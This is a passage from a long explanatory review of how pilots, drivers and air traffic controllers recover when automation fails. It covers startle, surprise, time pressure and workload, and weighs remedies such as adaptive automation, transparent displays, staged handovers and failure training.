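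People with only the guidance line did little worse than those working manually, while those with full automation had many more collisions and entries into forbidden space. All three groups were facing the failure for the first time, so the differences between them are evidence about the degree of automation but cannot show how much unfamiliarity worsened performance. The failed trial was also harder than the routine ones because the alarm was out as well.

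### Ten crews and a fuel leak

Man4Gen, a European research project led by the Dutch and German aerospace laboratories, studied how pilots move from monitoring to active control. It ran from 2012 to 2015 (Flight Safety Foundation, *Partners and Programs*). *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) reports a study that ran alongside the project. Ten two-pilot crews faced a problem with the fuel system of an Airbus A330, a system that normally runs with almost no help from the pilots.

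The crews were two-thirds of the way through a long Atlantic crossing and knew from their briefing that one of the two fuel computers was out of service. During the flight the automatic fuel management failed, which helped to hide a leak of 1.5 kilograms per second. The crews had to work out what was happening and choose an airport. Mohrmann and colleagues then used the crews' plans and the aircraft's performance data to calculate how much fuel each crew would have had on landing.

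| Measure | Best crew | Worst crew |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel left on arrival | 4,470 kg | −500 kg |
| Share of the fuel at risk that leaked away | 41% | 94% |
| Distance flown beyond the shortest diversion | 6% | 49% |

The negative figure means one crew would have run out of fuel before landing. Two others would have arrived with only about 400 and 500 kilograms left. While the leak continued, a ten-minute delay meant 900 kilograms less fuel.

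The weaker crews often kept looking for a rule. They reset the computers several times, waited for another warning, or assumed that a checklist would solve the problem. Crews who understood how a fuel system works, even in general terms, were better at choosing a checklist and recognising its limits. This roughly matches what Rasmussen's scheme would predict when no single procedure fits.

Mohrmann and colleagues found that differences between crews did not follow directly from rank, experience or pairing, although pilots with less time on the A330 were more likely to over-rely on checklists. To link behaviour to performance, they ordered the crews by performance and looked for behaviour that changed from one crew to the next. With ten crews, some of those links could easily be coincidences, even though the researchers classified the behaviour before they saw the results.

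In the study, qualified crews facing the same confusing failure had a wide range of outcomes. No group faced a familiar failure, so the crews might have varied almost as much with a leak they had practised.

### A silent failure and an announced one

Failures also differ in whether anything alerts the operator. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) had 37 drivers do a word search while a simulated automated car drove. In one condition, the turn signals stopped showing on the car's screens during an overtaking manoeuvre, and nothing drew attention to the fault. In another, a ransom message demanding £200 in Bitcoin filled the central screen. The car kept driving properly in both cases and issued no takeover request.

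Only 6 drivers took control after the silent failure and 9 after the ransom message, which is not a reliable difference. The software lost data for 5 drivers in one condition and 4 in the other. Only one of the six said they had noticed the missing signals. Fewer drivers went back to the word search after the ransom message, so the message did affect what they paid attention to.

The drivers who took over steered less steadily than the automation. Their wheel angle varied about 1.7 times as much after the silent failure and 3.2 times as much after the ransom message. But they held their speed more steadily than the automation after the silent failure and about as steadily after the ransom message, though they drove around 5 mph slower. One driver crashed four seconds after the message appeared.

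Much of the apparent steering impairment may be unrelated to the failures. Payre and colleagues compared drivers who steered by hand with drivers who left the computer steering, and a person might turn the wheel more than a computer on any drive. The groups were also small and self-selected, and the drivers who took over trusted the car less. A fairer test would compare drivers who take over after a failure with drivers who choose to take over at the same place on the road without one.

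The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of announcing a failure. A ransom demand is much stranger and more alarming than a missing turn signal, so a difference between the two conditions could come from the content of the message.

### Is it unfamiliarity or difficulty?

In these experiments, only Landman and colleagues gave the same pilots an identical failure with and without warning, but they had to distract the pilots to do it. Casner's team changed the form of the emergency. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* treats urgency and familiarity as separate factors among pilot trainees, which helps keep time pressure out of the comparison. However, two equally urgent events can still differ in how hard they are to diagnose.

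There is therefore fairly good evidence that experienced pilots do worse when a failure surprises them. The evidence that they do worst when no procedure fits is weaker, resting on Rasmussen's theory, the behaviour of a few crews, and accidents in which the failure was both new to the crew and hard to handle. Rarity probably harms recovery mainly because people neither expect rare failures nor practise handling them.

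Researchers could control for difficulty by using two faults and two groups of operators. One group practises fault A and the other fault B, and both groups then face both faults in random order. Each fault is familiar to half the operators and unfamiliar to the rest, so if one fault is harder, it affects the familiar and unfamiliar results equally.

Suppose the average recovery times came out like this:

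| | Operators who practised it | Operators who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 20 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Fault B | 40 seconds | 55 seconds |

Unfamiliarity adds 15 seconds to recovery from either fault. An experimenter who trained everyone on fault A and then tested them on an unexpected fault B would see recovery times of 20 seconds for A and 55 for B, and might attribute the whole 35-second gap to unfamiliarity. Practising fault B would not remove the other 20 seconds, which would shrink only if the fault itself were made easier to diagnose or correct.

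## How do startle, time pressure and workload affect recovery?

The way a failure happens can make recovery harder, whatever the fault is. An alarm may startle the operator, there may be little time to respond, and several tasks may need attention at once after an hour with almost nothing to do. Stress does not account for all of these difficulties, because fear and a shortage of time can each occur without the other.

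### Startle and surprise

Startle is a brief reflex to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus, such as a gunshot. People blink, tense the face and neck, and stop what they are doing. Martin, Murray and Bates report in *Startle, Freeze and Denial* that the first signs can appear within 14 milliseconds, while processing something new takes more than 500 milliseconds. If the threat seems real, a longer stress response follows, with a faster heartbeat and a release of adrenaline.

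Surprise is a mismatch between what happens and what the person expected. It can come on slowly and isn't always frightening. Lightning can startle a pilot who already knows thunderstorms are nearby. A display that quietly goes blank can surprise a pilot without startling them. An autopilot that suddenly shuts off can both startle and surprise, as Inside Science points out.

Incident reports suggest that pilots do not always distinguish startle from surprise. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* cites a search of US reports from 1994 to 2013 that found 902 involving surprise and 134 involving startle. Only 37 per cent of the startle incidents involved an intense stimulus such as a loud noise, so some of the pilots who reported being startled had probably been surprised instead.

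### A new explanation at the worst moment

Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, sets out a model first published with four colleagues in 2017. It borrows the idea of a frame, or working explanation, from the data/frame model. A bad recovery could go through these steps:

1. The pilot perceives, interprets and acts within the current frame.
2. Something happens that looks threatening. The pilot startles, stress rises, and attention goes to the source.
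3. The event does not fit the frame, and the mismatch is large enough for the pilot to notice. This is the surprise.
4. The pilot has to decide whether to keep, elaborate or replace the frame.
5. Stress rises again, because the task has become harder and the pilot realises that the old frame is no use.
6. Stress takes away some of the attention and working memory (the information a person can hold in mind and use) that step 4 requires.

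The pilot therefore has to reinterpret the situation when doing so is hardest. If the threat persists, the pilot's stress may keep rising.

Reframing can fail even when a crew is under little stress. In 2013 a Boeing 737 approaching Brisbane began to climb because the crew had selected the wrong autopilot mode, so they disconnected the autopilot. Later the aircraft banked left, because the rudder was slightly deflected and the autopilot was no longer correcting for it. The crew blamed the autopilot again, and took 80 seconds to realise that it was off. Landman attributes this to the earlier frame coming to mind most easily. The research project began under the title "Inducing startle response in flight crew", but Landman came to see surprise as the larger problem.

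The model's most distinctive prediction is that stress does more harm when a pilot has to reframe. Suppose average recovery times came out like this:

| | Calm pilots | Stressed pilots |
|---|---|---|
| The failure fits the pilot's frame | 4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| The pilot has to reframe | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |

Stress adds 2 seconds in the first row and 10 in the second. If it added 2 seconds in both rows, the last figure would be 12. None of the simulator experiments below tested for this pattern, so they support only separate parts of the model.

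### An explosion before the decision

Martin, Murray and Bates had eighteen qualified pilots fly an approach in an airliner simulator. The cloud base was 100 feet below decision altitude, the height at which a pilot who can't see the runway must stop descending and go around. The startling stimulus, which Landman describes as a fire alarm and a loud explosion, came 40 feet above decision altitude. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet per minute, the pilots had a little over three seconds before they had to decide.

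*A Flight Simulator Study of the Impairment Effects of Startle on Pilots* (Martin, Murray and colleagues, 2016) describes considerable cognitive impairment in about a third of participants. Five pilots performed normally, six were slightly slow, and the other seven either went around immediately or delayed badly. Three pilots descended below 100 feet above the ground, and two landed from severely unstable approaches.

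Seven of eighteen is nearer 40 per cent, and the group combines opposite responses. Going around three seconds early after what sounds like an explosion is a much smaller mistake than continuing towards a runway the pilot can't see, if it is a mistake at all. Some of the delay could also have come from pilots wondering whether the noise meant the aircraft was on fire, which would slow even a pilot who had not been startled.

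Martin and colleagues also interviewed pilots about 45 critical events, and the pilots reported brief denial in 15 of them. One described a captain who froze during a steep descent and did not respond even when the first officer hit him. The captain recovered when the plane came out of the cloud, heading for an apartment block. These accounts show that trained pilots can freeze, but not how often freezing is fatal, because they come only from survivors.

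### Surprise without more fear

Twenty airline pilots in a stall experiment by Landman and colleagues followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them, but stress seems to have played little part. Among the fifteen pilots whose heart rates were compared, the increase was about 14 beats per minute whether or not they expected the stall. Anxiety ratings averaged 3.3 out of 10 when the pilots expected the stall and 4.1 when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. When the stall was unexpected, startle ratings were higher (4.3, compared with 1.2) and a measure of sweating rose more.

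This result fits the part of the model in which a mismatch does harm by itself. It is weak evidence on whether stress makes reframing harder, because stress hardly differed between the two conditions. After correction for multiple comparisons, the pilots did not report clearly more confusion when surprised. That slightly weakens an explanation based on losing the right frame, although the pilots were asked only whether they had immediately known how to respond.

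In an earlier study that Landman describes, Schroeder and colleagues also misled pilots about what was coming and then stalled the aircraft on final approach. Seventy-eight per cent of the pilots made errors in a recovery they had practised many times. The study had no expected stall for comparison, so some of them might have made the same errors even if they had known the stall was coming.

Landman found clearer evidence for the effect of a wrong frame in non-pilots. In two experiments, one in a simulator and one in flight, participants were misled about which way the aircraft was banked and then asked to level it. They sometimes misread the artificial horizon and steered the wrong way. They made this error too quickly for startle or stress to have overwhelmed them first, though some then took considerable time to correct it.

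### How much attention does startle take?

*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) reports a more direct attempt to separate startle from surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios in a simulated light aircraft. The events included an engine failure, a lightning strike, shifting cargo and a false stall warning. As they flew, the pilots heard numbers through a headset and clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Slower clicks meant they had less attention to spare.

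After each scenario, the pilots rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5. Each extra point of startle was associated with a delay of 49 milliseconds, while surprise had no separate effect. Neither rating predicted how many numbers the pilots got right.

The difference between the lowest and highest scores on the startle scale would therefore account for only about a fifth of a second of delay. After the researchers had allowed for startle and surprise, the engine failure still slowed responses by 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, and accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points. The pilots had to keep the aircraft straight by hand, which apparently took more attention than being startled did. The delay soon faded after the lightning strike and the failure of the main display, neither of which required the pilots to do this.

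The result for surprise is weaker evidence against Landman's model than it looks. The researchers designed the eight scenarios to differ in surprise, but the analysis removed the average differences between them. It therefore tested only whether a pilot who found an event unusually surprising also clicked unusually slowly. The more surprising scenarios did have longer delays (a correlation of .72 across scenarios), but they also tended to be more startling, and eight scenarios are too few to separate the effects of surprise and startle.

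Laboratory studies disagree about whether startle impairs performance. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) cites evidence that tracking gets worse for the first few seconds and then recovers, and Martin and colleagues cite impairments lasting up to 30 seconds. Two experiments used a memory task in which people compare each item in a series with an earlier one. In *Investigating the Effect of Startle on Cognitive Performance Using a N-back Task*, a startling sound slightly slowed responses but left accuracy much the same. In *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity* (2025), people did modestly better after the startling sound when the task was hardest, contrary to what the researchers expected.

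The study of 26 pilots suggests that people in a laboratory can compensate because nothing threatens them, but it also acknowledges that its own pilots knew they were in no danger. Unlike the laboratory participants, the pilots also had to fly an aircraft, which left them less attention for compensating.

### What acute stress does to attention

Landman's account of stress relies on attentional control theory, which Michael Eysenck and colleagues developed in general psychology to explain the effects of anxiety. People direct their attention partly by their goals and partly by whatever is conspicuous. Anxiety shifts the balance towards what is conspicuous, especially if it looks threatening. It also reduces working memory and makes it harder to switch between complex tasks. In a cockpit, the effects might look like this:

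| Effect of acute stress | What a pilot might do |
|---|---|
| Attention narrows | Watch the falling airspeed and miss the growing bank |
| One cue takes over | Keep trying to silence an alarm |
| The pilot considers fewer options | Head for the planned airport without looking for a nearer one |
| Familiar responses win | Use the drill for a more common failure |

Two accounts differ on where a stressed pilot will look. In one, conspicuous signals capture attention, so the pilot should be drawn from one alarm to the next. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* instead describes attention narrowing to whatever might confirm the pilot's mistaken understanding of the situation. Such a pilot might ignore a loud warning and keep checking one quiet gauge. Both accounts could be right for different people or moments, and eye-movement recordings could help show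 which applies.

According to a study for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, people under startle and surprise can discard well-learned procedures for the first thing that comes to mind. This can still be a return to habit, because what comes to mind first may be an older and simpler habit. When Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled on approach, the pilot pulled back on the controls, although recovery required lowering the nose. Strong habits don't need much stress to take over. Landman notes that all twenty pilots in the stall experiment levelled the wings without first giving priority to lowering the nose, even when they expected the stall and had just practised the recovery.

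Some arousal probably helps. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, a 2026 review, covers seven studies of stress in pilots and reports both benefits and harms. Acute stress tended to improve working memory, and social pressure improved perception and mental flexibility. Some of these findings come from comparing pilots before and after a stressful event, so practice at the tests could account for part of the improvement.

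Psychologists often draw the relationship between arousal and performance as an upside-down U, with performance best at moderate arousal. That is plausible for a supervisor who has been half asleep. But the curve can fit almost any result unless researchers say beforehand where the peak lies for a given task.

### Time pressure

A short time budget can make a recovery fail even if the operator feels no fear. Suppose a fault has three possible causes, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and each needs a different remedy. Checking one cause takes 10 seconds and applying a remedy takes 15. An operator with only 15 seconds has no time to check and can only apply the most likely remedy, which is right 60 per cent of the time. With 25 seconds, the operator can check the most likely cause first and, if it is ruled out, apply the remedy for the second, which raises the figure to 90 per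 cent. With 35 seconds, the operator can make two checks and always identify the cause.

Now suppose another operator is startled and does nothing useful for the first ten seconds:

| Time budget | Chance that a calm operator succeeds | Chance that a startled operator succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 35 seconds | 100% | 90% |
| 25 seconds | 90% | 60% |
| 15 seconds | 60% | 0% |

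The startle is the same in every row, but it doesn't affect recovery when the pilot has a minute to spare, and it prevents recovery when the pilot has only fifteen seconds. Martin's pilots had about three seconds, which puts them near the bottom of such a table. A pilot who loses ten seconds at cruising altitude may have time to make them up, unless the pilot also puts the aircraft into a worse state, as the startled crew of Air France Flight 447 may have done.

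The driving studies cover far more people than the cockpit experiments, but they mostly concern time pressure rather than fear. The drivers who did better with more time were mostly in simulators, where they had little to fear, so time pressure alone seems enough to make a takeover worse.

### From too little work to too much

A supervisor can also go from having too little to do to having too much within seconds. Suppose a pilot monitoring the autopilot spends 6 seconds of each minute checking instruments. After a failure, the pilot has to fly (30 seconds of each minute), diagnose the fault (25), read a checklist (20) and talk to an air traffic controller (10). That makes 85 seconds of work per minute, so some of it has to wait or go undone.

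A pilot who had been flying by hand would face the same 85 seconds. If that pilot recovers as badly as one who had been monitoring the automation, the overload is to blame. The jump in workload itself matters only if the monitoring pilot does worse with the same work to do.

Low workload before a failure might slow a pilot's recovery for two main reasons. First, a pilot with little to do stops following the aircraft and lacks information when the automation fails. Second, according to Young and Stanton's malleable attentional resources theory, which Landman cites, a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit an undemanding task, so less is available when demand rises. If the theory is right, even a pilot who knows exactly what the aircraft is doing would be slow to respond.

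The results conflict. Long waits and long automated drives slowed people's responses, but ten minutes of automation did not clearly harm people who then took a task back. The student controllers tested by Griffiths and colleagues missed more failures when they were busier or more tired than usual. Time on task could explain some of the disagreement, since harm appears more readily in long sessions. None of these studies combined a long quiet period with a sudden overload, so they leave the effect of that jump in workload largely untested.

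To test whether low workload itself impairs recovery, researchers would need to keep people equally well informed about the system. They could have two groups supervise the same automation, with one also doing mental arithmetic, and pause before the failure to tell everyone the state of the system. If the arithmetic group recovered better from the same failure, that would support the idea that attention shrinks when workload is low. If the groups did equally well, that would suggest the main danger of a quiet shift is losing track of the system.

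A quiet spell may have the small advantage of reducing startle. Landman notes that people startle more strongly when they are already tense, which is why films build tension before a sudden fright. A relaxed supervisor might therefore be less startled by an alarm than a pilot who has been worrying about the weather, but more surprised by it.

### Fear in a simulator

Landman explains that, for ethical reasons, researchers may not mislead participants into feeling unsafe and must warn them about unpleasant experiences before they agree to take part. Pilots also expect something to go wrong in a simulator, so they are more alert than they would be six hours into a real flight.

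Surprise is easier to produce, because an experimenter can lead pilots to expect a different event. But the same deception seldom works twice on the same pilot, so each pilot may provide only one recovery made while surprised. With a single attempt, it is hard to tell whether the pilot responded well or was lucky.

Landman's team compensated for the lack of real danger by adding distractions, combining failures and limiting the pilots' options to put them under time pressure. These measures make a scenario harder, but not necessarily more frightening. An experiment can therefore understate the effect of fear and still exaggerate how badly pilots recover, because pilots seldom face added demands such as filling in a questionnaire when an aircraft stalls in a real failure.

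## What makes recovery faster and safer?

Designers could avoid the out-of-the-loop problem by leaving people in manual control, but they would lose the better routine performance that automation brings. Most remedies involve a smaller version of this tradeoff. They add burdens to normal operation, such as extra work or training time, and help only when the automation fails.

### Weighing routine costs against failures

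Suppose a company has to choose between two systems. System A leaves more of the work to the operator and costs 2 units an hour in routine use, counting delays, errors and effort. System B does more of the work and costs 1 unit an hour. Operators recover fairly well when A fails, so each failure costs 200 units on average. They recover badly when B fails, and each failure costs 2,000. If both systems fail *f* times an hour, the total costs per hour are

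A: 2 + 200*f*

B: 1 + 2,000*f*

B saves 1 unit an hour but loses 1,800 more units per failure, so it is better only if failures happen less often than about once every 1,800 hours.

| Average time between failures | Hourly cost of A | Hourly cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 2.40 | 5.00 |
| 1,800 hours | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| 10,000 hours | 2.02 | 1.20 |

The company may not know B's failure rate. If B fails once in 1,800 hours on average, it still has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,800 hours of testing without a failure. The company would need about 5,400 failure-free hours to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below the break-even point, and that result would apply only to the conditions tested. It might also reject B whatever the average cost, because a few of those failures could kill people.

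Helping operators recover can change which system is the better choice. Suppose a new display does this and cuts the cost of a failure of B from 2,000 units to 800, but reading it adds 0.1 units an hour to the routine cost. B is then better if failures occur less than once in about 670 hours. The 2014 meta-analysis can't provide such figures for real systems, because its rankings show which system did better but not by how much.

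### Leaving the operator part of the job

An FAA design standard requires designers to give users an active role through relevant and meaningful tasks, however automated the system is, on the grounds that people cannot stay aware of a system's state passively. A button that operators must press every ten minutes to prove they are awake would not meet this standard, because they learn nothing about the process by pressing it.

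Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment suggests that having operators carry out decisions themselves aids recovery. But automating that step helped most in routine work, so leaving it to operators gives up that benefit.

If designers lower the degree of automation, a failure does less harm, but the automation also helps less while it works. The 2014 meta-analysis concluded that this trade-off is general and that no middle degree of automation avoids it.

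His own robotic-arm experiment supports the middle option more than that phrase suggests. The guidance line improved routine performance compared with manual control and did little harm when it was wrong. An organization that chose it would give up the autopilot's extra speed and accuracy but avoid most of the extra collisions after a failure.

That failure was the participants' first, so the experiment is a reasonable test of an unexpected failure. The test with 204 student air traffic controllers is a less reasonable one, because each student faced six missed conflicts of the same kind. Students recovered faster with the lower degree of automation, but they also raised more false alarms, which would cause needless climbs and radio calls in a real sector.

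### Automation that hands work back

Adaptive automation changes how much of the work it does during a shift. It can take over a task when the operator is overloaded and return it later, or give work to an operator who has had too little to do. The designer has to decide what triggers the change, which could be a drop in the operator's performance, a physical sign of the operator's state, or an event such as a rise in traffic.

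In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019) used brain signals to adjust the level of automation. Fourteen professional Italian air traffic controllers supervised simulated traffic around Munich airport in two 45-minute sessions. In one session, the automation stayed at its highest level and resolved conflicts by itself. In the other, a computer estimated each controller's vigilance from electrodes on the scalp. Every five minutes, the computer reduced the automation if vigilance had mostly been low and restored it if vigilance had mostly been high.

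At the reduced level of automation, controllers had to accept incoming aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand. The screen highlighted aircraft they had not looked at for a while and displayed questions about the traffic. Their sector also grew larger.

| Measure | Automation always high | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in vigilance score from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |
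| Share of the session that the computer classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Average workload rating | 38 | 43 (not a reliable difference) |

These results show that the system changed the controllers' brain activity, but not that it made them better at recovering. Di Flumeri and colleagues did not measure the controllers' performance, and no one had to take over after a failure. The same score that triggered the changes also served as the main measure of success.

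It is also unclear whether the score measured vigilance. To calibrate it, the researchers had each controller monitor traffic for 15 minutes. They assumed that vigilance was high in the first five minutes, when they asked two questions about the traffic, and low in the last five. The computer may therefore have learned to distinguish answering questions from sitting quietly. The reduced level of automation also came with questions, which may have affected the score.

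The eye-movement results are not much clearer. Controllers looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive session, but when automation was reduced they had to accept each aircraft by hand, so they had a reason to look even if they were no more alert. The researchers had planned to treat more frequent fixations as a sign of vigilance. When controllers made slightly fewer in the adaptive session, the researchers interpreted this as more careful looking.

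A fairer test would also change the automation at random times in one session, as Di Flumeri and colleagues suggest. If random changes kept controllers just as alert, an employer could hand work back on a timer, without electrodes. The system also reviewed vigilance only every five minutes, so even with better sensors, a controller who became drowsy just after a review could face a failure before the system reacted.

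Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) proposed a more direct trigger when they reported their earlier experiment with 102 students. The system would predict how well the operator would take over if the automation failed at that moment, and adjust in advance rather than wait for signs of strain. This is the right quantity to predict, but the predictors, such as trust, did not replicate when Griffiths and colleagues tested them again in 2025.

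Even an accurate prediction that a controller would recover badly might not be enough to choose the right response. Bored and overloaded controllers would probably both recover badly, but a bored controller may need more work and an overloaded one may need less. Handing aircraft back to an overloaded controller would make the overload worse.

### Showing what the automation is doing

Wickens suggests that transparency might help operators take over while still letting the automation do most of the work. A transparent display gives operators the information they need to take over by explaining what the automation is doing and why, or by showing the raw data behind its decisions.

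He supports this with the air traffic control experiment, in which a side-view display of aircraft heights reduced the effect of an aid's first failure. The ordinary radar screen showed traffic from above, so it was hard to see that a recommended climb would lead into a third aircraft. The side view also improved routine performance a little, and participants who had it answered questions about the traffic better, whether or not the aid was reliable.

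This is some of the better evidence for any remedy, because it covers performance on a first failure and shows no loss in routine work. But the side view may have helped mostly because the ordinary screen showed aircraft heights poorly, and controllers need to know those heights even when working by hand. Researchers could check this by giving the view to controllers who have no automated aid. If it helped them as much, the original experiment would be evidence for the value of a good traffic display, but little evidence for the value of transparency.

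The view was also well suited to revealing this mistake, because it showed heights and the aid had recommended a bad change of height. If the aid had used an out-of-date position for one aircraft, both displays might have shown the same wrong position. The failure was new to the controllers, but the experiment did not test a failure that the display's designers had overlooked.

A display can also show how close the automation is to its limits. On China Airlines Flight 006, the autopilot had used most of its available correction 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. A gauge of the remaining correction would have shown the problem growing while the wings were still almost level. The captain might have missed the gauge, since he did not respond to the bank angle shown next to the airspeed he was watching. An alert when the correction was nearly used up would have been harder to miss,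 but it would also sound on flights where the autopilot was controlling the plane well.

For autonomous ships, Zhang and colleagues recommend displays that show which collision rule the ship is applying. An operator who took over in the middle of a turn could see that the ship was giving way to another vessel and had not drifted off course. They also propose a system that estimates the operator's state and selects what to explain and when, to avoid overloading the operator. In an unfamiliar failure, the system's own assessment of the situation may be wrong, and it may leave out information that a busy operator needs.

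### Checking on demand

Designers can reduce clutter with a checking tool that operators use only when they want it. For example, a controller might click on an aircraft to see its predicted path and the aircraft it will pass closest to. The only burden the tool adds to routine work is the time spent on checks.

A tool for checking the automation's instructions helps more with wrong instructions than with missing ones. If the automation tells an aircraft to climb, the controller can check that climb, but if it overlooks a conflict, the screen doesn't show the controller what to check. Twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, and checking them all at two seconds each would take more than six minutes. A more useful tool would list the five pairs that come closest among those the automation has classified as safe, which the controller could check in ten seconds. But if the tool used the same faulty data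 as the automation, it would give false reassurance.

The tool would also depend on people having time to use it. The student controllers missed more conflicts when they were busier than usual, which is when they would be least likely to run a voluntary check. An organization could require checks at set intervals, but operators would then have to do them during quiet hours too.

### Making the switch easier

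During a takeover, people spend some of the time finding things on the screen and remembering how to use the controls. *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits* (Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez, 1992), a US Naval Research Laboratory study, tested whether a better interface could reduce this time. Twenty people tracked an enemy aircraft with a joystick while classifying other targets as hostile or neutral. Whenever the tracking became difficult, a computer took over the classification, and it handed the task back when the tracking became easier.

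Targets appeared either as moving symbols on a map or as rows in a table, and people responded by touching the screen or using a keypad. Five people used each of the four combinations. To measure how much slower people were just after a handover, Ballas and colleagues compared how long they took to make their first and seventh decisions.

| Interface | First decision | Seventh decision |
|---|---|---|
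| Map and touchscreen | Fast | About as fast |
| Map and keypad | Slow | Faster |
| Table and touchscreen | Slow | Faster |
| Table and keypad | Slow | Still slow |

People using the map and touchscreen had almost no trouble resuming the task. People using the table and keypad (bottom row) also improved little between the first and seventh decisions, but only because they stayed slow. A designer who looked only at the change between those decisions might mistakenly think the table and keypad made for a good handover.

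Over all decisions, the four interfaces did not differ significantly in speed or accuracy, so a test of routine performance alone would not have shown the advantage of the map and touchscreen. People using the touchscreen took over classification faster, but they tracked the enemy aircraft less well just after they resumed classifying, probably because pointing with one hand interfered with steering with the other.

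The best display also depended on the decision. People resumed more easily with the map when they had to judge how a target was behaving, and with the table when they only had to confirm a colour. An emergency can require both kinds of decision, so one display may not suit the whole recovery.

In this experiment, the computer repeatedly handed back a task it had been doing correctly. People with the map noticed that activity picked up just before each handover, which warned them that it was coming. A sudden failure might come without that warning. The results support using the interface for routine handovers, but the experiment did not test it in unfamiliar failures.

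An operator returning to a task may also need to know what happened in the meantime. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes two aids that Scott and colleagues compared for people who had been distracted while supervising several drones. One played back a short recording of recent events, and the other showed a timeline with the main events bookmarked.

Sped-up replay and a bookmarked timeline would suit situations with different amounts of time available. Two minutes of events played at ten times normal speed take 12 seconds to watch, which is acceptable for a drone circling safely but far too long for a car approaching an obstacle. A timeline lets the operator go straight to one event, but only if the software bookmarked it. In an unfamiliar failure, the crucial event may be one that nobody programmed the software to bookmark.

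### Warning earlier and handing over in stages

An earlier warning gives the operator more time to work out what is happening, and drivers who had more time generally took over better. But the automation then has to predict trouble further ahead, and is more likely to be wrong. For example, a warning 10 seconds before a car reaches its limits might be right nine times in ten, while one 60 seconds ahead might be right only half the time. Drivers would get used to taking over unnecessarily, and might respond more slowly to the warnings that mattered.

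In a staged handover, a car might first prompt the driver to look up, then return the steering, and keep controlling the distance to the car in front until the driver is steering steadily. This suits planned takeovers, such as leaving a motorway. In an emergency there may be no time for stages. Partial control also risks mode confusion, because a driver who has taken the wheel may not know whether the car will still brake.

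The machine can also create time. The earlier example of a car at 130 km/h, 253 metres from an obstacle, assumed that the car kept its speed until the driver braked. If it starts to slow down as soon as it gives the warning, the driver has longer:

| Car's braking while it waits for the driver | Time before the driver must brake fully |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 seconds |
| 2 m/s² | 8.2 seconds |
| 3 m/s² | No limit, because the car stops after about 217 metres |

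Slowing at 2 m/s² gives the driver 3.5 more seconds, more than most warnings or displays could save. But the car will also slow down for false alarms, which annoys its passengers and may surprise the driver behind. Slowing also doesn't help when the car fails to detect an obstacle.

### Training with failures

Operators can experience failures in training before they meet one at work. Drivers respond sooner to a second takeover than to a first, and people in the 1992 monitoring experiment caught more failures when the computer's reliability varied. Both results concern repeated failures of the same kind, so they are evidence that people can get better at handling familiar failures. However, trainees who see many failures may distrust good automation and spend time on needless checks during routine work.

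Unfamiliar failures need a different kind of practice, since trainers can't rehearse an event that nobody has thought of. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research organisation TNO, some of whom also worked on the surprise-stall experiment, tried making practice less predictable. Twenty airline pilots each flew fourteen practice runs in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, with either an engine failure or a faulty rudder.

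The researchers told half the pilots beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated the same runs one after another. They told the other half only that something would fail, and explained the fault after the first run of each pair. They also mixed the faults together for this second group and varied the side, timing and weather.

In the test, the right engine gradually lost power during take-off, the left one faltered briefly, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised handling these faults separately but had never had to land with them together. Below about 80 knots, the controls could no longer counter the uneven thrust, so each pilot had to work out that they needed to land fast, or to use little power and descend steeply.

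Pilots whose practice had been unpredictable understood the situation better and performed better. During practice, though, they had taken longer to identify the faults, so an instructor who judged the training by performance at the time might have preferred the predictable version.

A second surprise test, unrelated to uneven thrust, had the displayed airspeed slowly fall below the true airspeed. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly. The training therefore seems to have taught pilots to apply what they knew about uneven thrust in a new situation, and there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest general benefit.

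This is one of the few tests of a remedy in a partly unfamiliar failure. But the pilots were already flying by hand, so they did not have to take over from automation. The test also came soon after the practice, so it does not show whether the benefit lasts for months, which airlines would need to know. European and US regulators had already decided by 2018 to make training for surprise mandatory.

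There is less support for training with a more informative display. An ecological display shows the limits on what an operator can safely do, for example by marking the headings that would bring two aircraft too close together. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control*, performance on a conventional radar screen did not differ significantly between students who had trained with such a display and students who had trained with instructions. Some of the students who had used the display appeared to think more critically, which occasionally helped them solve a new kind of conflict but also delayed their actions. That delay would be a disadvantage when time was short.

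### Practising without automation

Regular practice should slow the loss of manual skill. Regulators in the United States and Europe encourage airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Quiet flights in good weather suit this practice because mistakes are easy to correct and the extra work doesn't distract the crew from anything urgent.

Flying by hand keeps up the skill of steering, but the airline pilots whom Casner's team tested in 2014 had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Practice would therefore have to include tasks such as finding the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument has failed. Much of this is safer to practise in a simulator, although simulator time is expensive and takes pilots away from paid flights.

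If doctors do one colonoscopy in five without the AI system, they keep practising unaided search, but those patients lose whatever benefit the system gives. A hospital could instead have doctors search recorded examinations. No patient would then go without the system, and doctors would still practise recognising growths, though not moving the instrument to find them.

Manual practice mainly helps with familiar tasks. A pilot who flies well by hand has more attention left for an unfamiliar fault, but still has to diagnose it.

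### Machines that can make themselves safe

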